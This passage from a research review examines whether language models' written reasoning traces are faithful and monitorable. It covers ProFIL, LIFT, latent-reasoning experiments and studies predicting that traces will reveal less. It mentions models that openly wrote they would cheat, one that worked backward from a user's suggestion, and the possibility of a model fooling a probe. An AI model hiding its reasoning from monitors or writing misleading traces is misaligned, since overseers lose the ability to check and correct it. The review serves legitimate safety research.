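Other researchers have looked inside the biological models themselves. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2. According to *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), earlier work with this autoencoder found features in layer 26 that respond to basic elements of a genome, including coding sequences, which specify proteins, and promoters, where a cell begins to copy a gene.

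*GENOME-FACTORY* (2026), a software library for DNA models, includes a tool for this kind of search. It trains a sparse autoencoder on a DNA model's representations of many sequences, then uses regression to find which features correlate with known properties, such as a sequence's length or whether it contains a particular short pattern. Researchers can check the matches against maps of genes and promoters, which exist for many genomes. The library's developers call the tool an initial step, not a validated method of discovery. Regression can only show that a feature and a property occur together.

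Such features show that a DNA model has learned something about how genomes are organized, but not that a language model connected to it uses this information. The version of BioReason that Fang and colleagues tested takes its DNA representation from an earlier layer of a much smaller Evo 2 model, which may not have the same features. Even if it does, the features must survive the conversion to Qwen3's format, and Qwen3 must have learned to respond to them. The probe results suggest that some information survives the conversion but goes unused. An experimenter could test whether BioReason uses a particular feature by switching that feature off in Evo 2's output and checking whether the trace or answer changes, but no one appears to have done this.

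In BioReason-Pro, this kind of information may reach the answer another way, through GO-GPT's predictions. These enter the prompt as text, which is the input that BioReason-Pro follows. Fallahpour and colleagues examined GO-GPT's attention as it predicted that a protein binds DNA. In 63 proteins outside its training data, the attention distinguished the residues that touch DNA from the others with an average score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Attention has its usual weakness as evidence here, but the result suggests that GO-GPT draws on relevant parts of the protein.

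## How training changes what the written reasoning shows

BioReason learned to write about DNA, and Chem-R about molecules, through training with rewards that did not measure whether their statements were true. Training also affects how much a model needs to write.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined four influences on what a model's written reasoning shows: pretraining (the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data.

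### Reasoning with no written steps

The study mainly measures how well a model reasons when it has to answer without writing any steps. It also measures how well a model can control the wording of its trace, an ability that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase.

Pretraining affects the first measure. Developers track pretraining by perplexity, which reflects how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens,

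log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

If a model gives each actual next token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens every time. The OpenAI study found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps. One plausible reason is that predicting the next line of a worked solution can take several inferences, which the model has to make in pretraining before it outputs the next token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this correlation. Model size may explain part of the correlation, since larger models tend to have both lower perplexity and more layers.

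Perplexity has recently begun to fall much faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's perplexity record and proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used these data to calculate that log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that.

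Some architectural changes also improve reasoning without written steps. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it outputs a token, so it can perform more operations that each build on the last. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly built this way, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, according to safety researchers, it reasons less in visible text. Raschka (2026) treats the architecture as a rumor in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* and questions whether looping is related to hidden reasoning at all.

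Suppose a derivation takes 20 dependent steps. A model that can do four steps before it has to write something down must write at least four intermediate results before the answer. A model that can do ten has to write only one. This is the main reason to expect traces to reveal less as models improve. The OpenAI study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces.

But neither measure tests faithfulness. A test without written steps produces no trace, so it can't show whether the traces a model writes at other times are accurate. The model that needs to write only one result might still write out all 20 steps and describe them correctly. The study calls its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, which is a different property from faithfulness.

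More direct measurements have had mixed results. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning, at the scale it examined, did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models to track properties that monitoring depends on. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

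The forecast is also easiest to defend for a fixed task. A future model may have the answer to a GPQA-Diamond question almost at once, as R1 did with MMLU questions. But scientists will presumably also give that model harder problems, and it may still need its trace as working memory for the hardest of them.

### Training a model to stop when it has the answer

Developers can also try to change the written reasoning. *Drop the Act* introduces ProFIL (probe-filtered reinforcement learning), which discourages a model from continuing to write after it has reached the answer.

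The researchers first collected traces from two distilled R1 models, forced an answer after each step and noted the first step at which that answer was correct. They call this the commitment point and count every later step as performative. If a trace has T steps and the commitment point is step c, then

performative share = (T − c) / (T − 1)

If a trace has ten steps and its forced answer is first correct after step 4, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. The researchers used these scores, which require no human judgment, as labels to train a probe on the original model's activations. They then froze the probe and a copy of that model.

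During reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes eight solutions to each problem. The frozen copy reads them, and the probe estimates how likely each step is to be performative. If the average estimate across a solution's steps reaches a threshold, the solution gets no reward and the model doesn't learn from it, even if the answer is right.

Suppose four of the eight solutions are correct and the filter rejects two of the correct ones. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The two remaining correct solutions get a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, so the model becomes more likely to write similar ones. The wrong solutions that pass the filter get a weight of about −0.6, and the rejected solutions get a weight of zero.

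The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with ProFIL. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and ToolUse contains tasks in which the model must call the right software tool. "Flagged" is the share of traces that the probe classifies as performative, except for ToolUse, where it is the average share of planning passages in a trace.

| Task | Flagged: ordinary / ProFIL | Reduction | Accuracy: ordinary / ProFIL | Change in length |
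|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% / 0.0% | 100% | 77.8% / 83.0% | −19% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7% / 7.6% | 72% | 21.4% / 18.3% | −4% |
| ToolUse | 52.7% / 46.8% | 11% | 52.9% / 55.9% | −18% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% / 0.8% | 50% | 62.4% / 62.4% | +5% |

The percentage reductions are hard to compare because the starting points differ widely. On GSM8K, the 100% reduction was from about three flagged traces in 500 to none, and on MMLU-Redux the count fell from eight to four. The ToolUse result is based on 68 traces, and its margins of error overlap. Only LiveCodeBench shows a large and clear change, from about 35 flagged traces out of 131 to 10.

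The effect on accuracy is least certain on LiveCodeBench. The paper's main table reports a rise from 30% to 37%, but those are the best scores reached during training. The finished models' scores, shown in the table above, favor ordinary training by about four problems. The researchers acknowledge the discrepancy. They trained only one model per condition, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

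Several controls suggest that the model did change what it writes. Penalizing length made the LiveCodeBench traces shorter than ProFIL did but raised the flagged share to 37.4%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. GPT-4.1, which judged 100 LiveCodeBench traces from each model without seeing the probe's scores, rated 49% faithful after ordinary training and 73% after ProFIL. A second judge compared pairs of traces and found the one from ordinary training more padded 71% of the time on GSM8K and 57% on LiveCodeBench. Oddly, this preference was weakest on the task where the probe found the largest change.

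The model might also have learned to fool the probe. To check this, the researchers made new labels by forced answering, and the probe still separated the two kinds of LiveCodeBench trace perfectly. It had scored lower, 0.928, on held-out traces from the original model, so the check may have used unusually clear examples.

Much of the text that ProFIL removed was a second write-up of a finished solution. On LiveCodeBench, 72% of the ordinary model's heavily performative traces started over under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation", while none of the ProFIL traces did.

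Removing such passages makes the trace a better guide to when the model reached its answer, but not necessarily to how. If a model has memorized the carbon-14 exercise, its commitment point comes at the first step, and ProFIL would favor a trace that stops there and omits the unneeded derivation. That trace still wouldn't show the reader that the answer was memorized. ProFIL also doesn't test the steps before the commitment point, which could leave out a hint or misstate a calculation. According to the paper, the method does not show whether the written steps caused the computation.

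ProFIL may also discourage useful checking. It keeps corrections, because a trace counts as committed only once the forced answer is right. But a check that confirms a right answer comes after this commitment point, so the probe may classify it as padding. The check may still be useful, because the model may have only weakly favored the answer at that point. In Dalton's additions, for example, early correct answers were often unstable.

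### Training the answer to depend on the steps

In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model's answer depend on more of the steps in its reasoning trace. To score a step, they replaced it with an irrelevant statement on a related subject and had the model write a new continuation. They took the statement from a collection of about 350,000 facts and equations and reworded it to match the trace. The step's score is the resulting drop in the log-probability of the original answer.

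They kept continuations that scored between 0.5 and 8, meaning the original answer had become between 1.6 and about 3,000 times less likely. In continuations that scored below 0.5, the model had typically ignored the replacement or corrected itself, and those above 8 were usually incoherent. They then trained the model on the continuations it had written after the replaced steps, giving more weight to those with higher scores. To protect accuracy, they added the correct answer to the end of the higher-scoring examples.

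The training questions came from six sets, including college-level science problems, but the tests covered only mathematics word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP) and yes-or-no questions that require combining facts (StrategyQA). For comparison, the researchers trained copies of the models on final answers alone. Each cell gives the average score per step before and after LIFT, with accuracy in parentheses.

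| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.16 → 1.71 (50% → 41%) | 1.04 → 2.01 (70% → 69%) | 0.07 → 0.72 (77% → 84%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.58 → 1.33 (90% → 87%) | 0.54 → 0.98 (97% → 95%) | 0.09 → 0.45 (87% → 91%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.59 → 1.12 (90% → 90%) | 0.47 → 0.91 (93% → 93%) | 0.03 → 0.58 (87% → 86%) |

The paper reports gains of 48% to 1,722%, with the largest on StrategyQA, where the starting score was close to zero. It also reports no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral's nine-point drop on GSM8K appears to exceed the paper's own margins of error.

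LIFT's main test closely resembles its training. In the training examples, an irrelevant statement leads a model away from its answer, and the test inserts such statements and measures how far they lead the model away. Models that detect a damaged step and work around it, as most did in von Recum and colleagues' experiments, score low. LIFT leaves those recoveries out of its training data, so it may partly teach a model not to correct itself.

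In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3 4B had to say whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast style of dance music, at a funeral. The question included the facts that funerals are somber and the music is upbeat. Before LIFT, replacing any step of the model's trace had no effect on its answer. After LIFT, each replacement made the original answer about 20 times less likely. But the question still contained everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader would have kept the original answer.

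When Swaroop and colleagues removed the training on correct answers, Qwen3 8B's score on GSM8K rose from 1.33 to 3.14, but its accuracy fell from 87% to 39%. A model that is easily confused can therefore get a high score.

Scores also rose when the researchers cut the trace short instead of inserting anything, from 3.47 to 4.66 for Qwen3 8B on GSM8K. This is better evidence that the answer came to depend more on the written steps, but it doesn't show that the steps are true or complete. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer probably depended on the cosine it wrote, even though it had worked backward from the user's suggestion to get that value. The paper doesn't include a hint test of models trained with LIFT, which would show whether they disclose more. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could appear more faithful than it is.

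*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a newer method that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output, without needing labelled examples or a monitor. The method made traces easier to monitor in three models whose traces the researchers had deliberately made less revealing. In other models, it made the trace more relevant to the final answer. Informativeness has a similar weakness as a substitute for faithfulness, because a trace can be highly informative about the answer just by stating it.

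### Models that reason in internal states

If models do more of their reasoning without words, researchers will have to look for the steps in the activations. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) tested how well this search works on a task where the researchers knew every intermediate value.

The experiment used CODI, which trains one model to solve a problem either by writing out the steps or by computing a fixed number of internal vectors, six by default, before answering. Training pushes the model's activations just before the answer in the vector version to match those in the written version. The model was a very small transformer with three layers.

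The task starts with a number, then repeatedly multiplies by the next number and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first result is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5. The second result, 5 × 4 + 1 = 21, is the answer.

In problems of this length, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate value (here 5) from all six vectors. To find out where this value affected the answer, they changed the second input and then patched in activations from the correct run. Patching the marker just before the vectors could restore the right answer every time, and patching the first or second vector restored it roughly 70% to 80% of the time. Patching any of the later vectors had no effect, although the value could still be read from them.

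The last input, 4, went directly to the position where the model writes its answer, without passing through the vectors. When Liang and Pan changed this input, patching the vectors never repaired the answer, but patching the answer position could repair it completely. The model computed the 5 in its vectors and combined it with the 4 only at the end.

In problems with three operations, both intermediate values were readable. In problems with four or more, only the last one or two were readable, even when there were 31 operations. Giving the model up to 20 vectors did not reliably make the earlier values readable.

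Liang and Pan explain this by how much the task requires the model to remember about earlier steps. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so the model no longer needs to know which of the two it started with. A multiplication merges values like this whenever the multiplier shares a factor with 50. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 20 share no factor with 50, so the chance that the last three multiplications all keep different values different is (20/49)³, or about 7%. The model can therefore often do well with a rough summary of the early steps.

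When the arithmetic is modulo a prime number such as 41, no multiplication turns two different values into the same one, so the answer depends on all the earlier steps. In this case, accuracy dropped sharply, and the late intermediate values were no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task built from arbitrary lookup tables, so the contrast doesn't depend on the arithmetic.

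This was a tiny model on an artificial task, so the result may not tell us much about how a large model would reason through a synthesis or a diagnosis. But it shows that a sequence of internal states need not contain a hidden version of the written steps. On the longer problems, a researcher looking for all 30 intermediate values would have found one or two, apparently because the model had learned to solve them without the rest.

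### Whether training favors faithful traces

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, regard traces as a useful but fragile source of evidence. They argue that traces can be useful even if they don't fully account for a model's reasoning. On hard tasks, models still have to use their traces as working memory, and models trained on human writing tend to use ordinary language there. The paper cites experiments in which models openly wrote that they were going to cheat.

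The same paper lists several ways this could break down. Much more reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the text drift from readable English, and new architectures could make written reasoning unnecessary. Rewarding the content or style of the trace could make it a less accurate record of how the model decides. This last warning applies to ProFIL, LIFT and the training that produced Chem-R-Faithful, because all three shape the trace directly. Korbak and colleagues don't reject such training, since it might also make models reason more safely. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

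In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for Anthropic, questioned whether reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful traces. He said it might, but "the chances are not very high". William Merrill, whose theoretical work shows how much written tokens can add to a transformer's power, told the magazine that nothing guarantees the text will be meaningful.

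Answer-only rewards had a limited effect on Chem-R's fabrications and on how often Claude mentioned hints, which fits Izmailov's doubt. Korbak and colleagues could accept both results, because their argument rests on what a model must write down to solve a hard task, not on what training rewards. The argument applies much better to the intermediate results of a long derivation than to the model's reasons for choosing one approach over another, which it may never need to write down.

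Outside researchers can't easily test either view on the strongest models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, though Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the company had released the chain of thought. Mathematicians can use the summary to follow the proof, but not to test whether the original trace was faithful.
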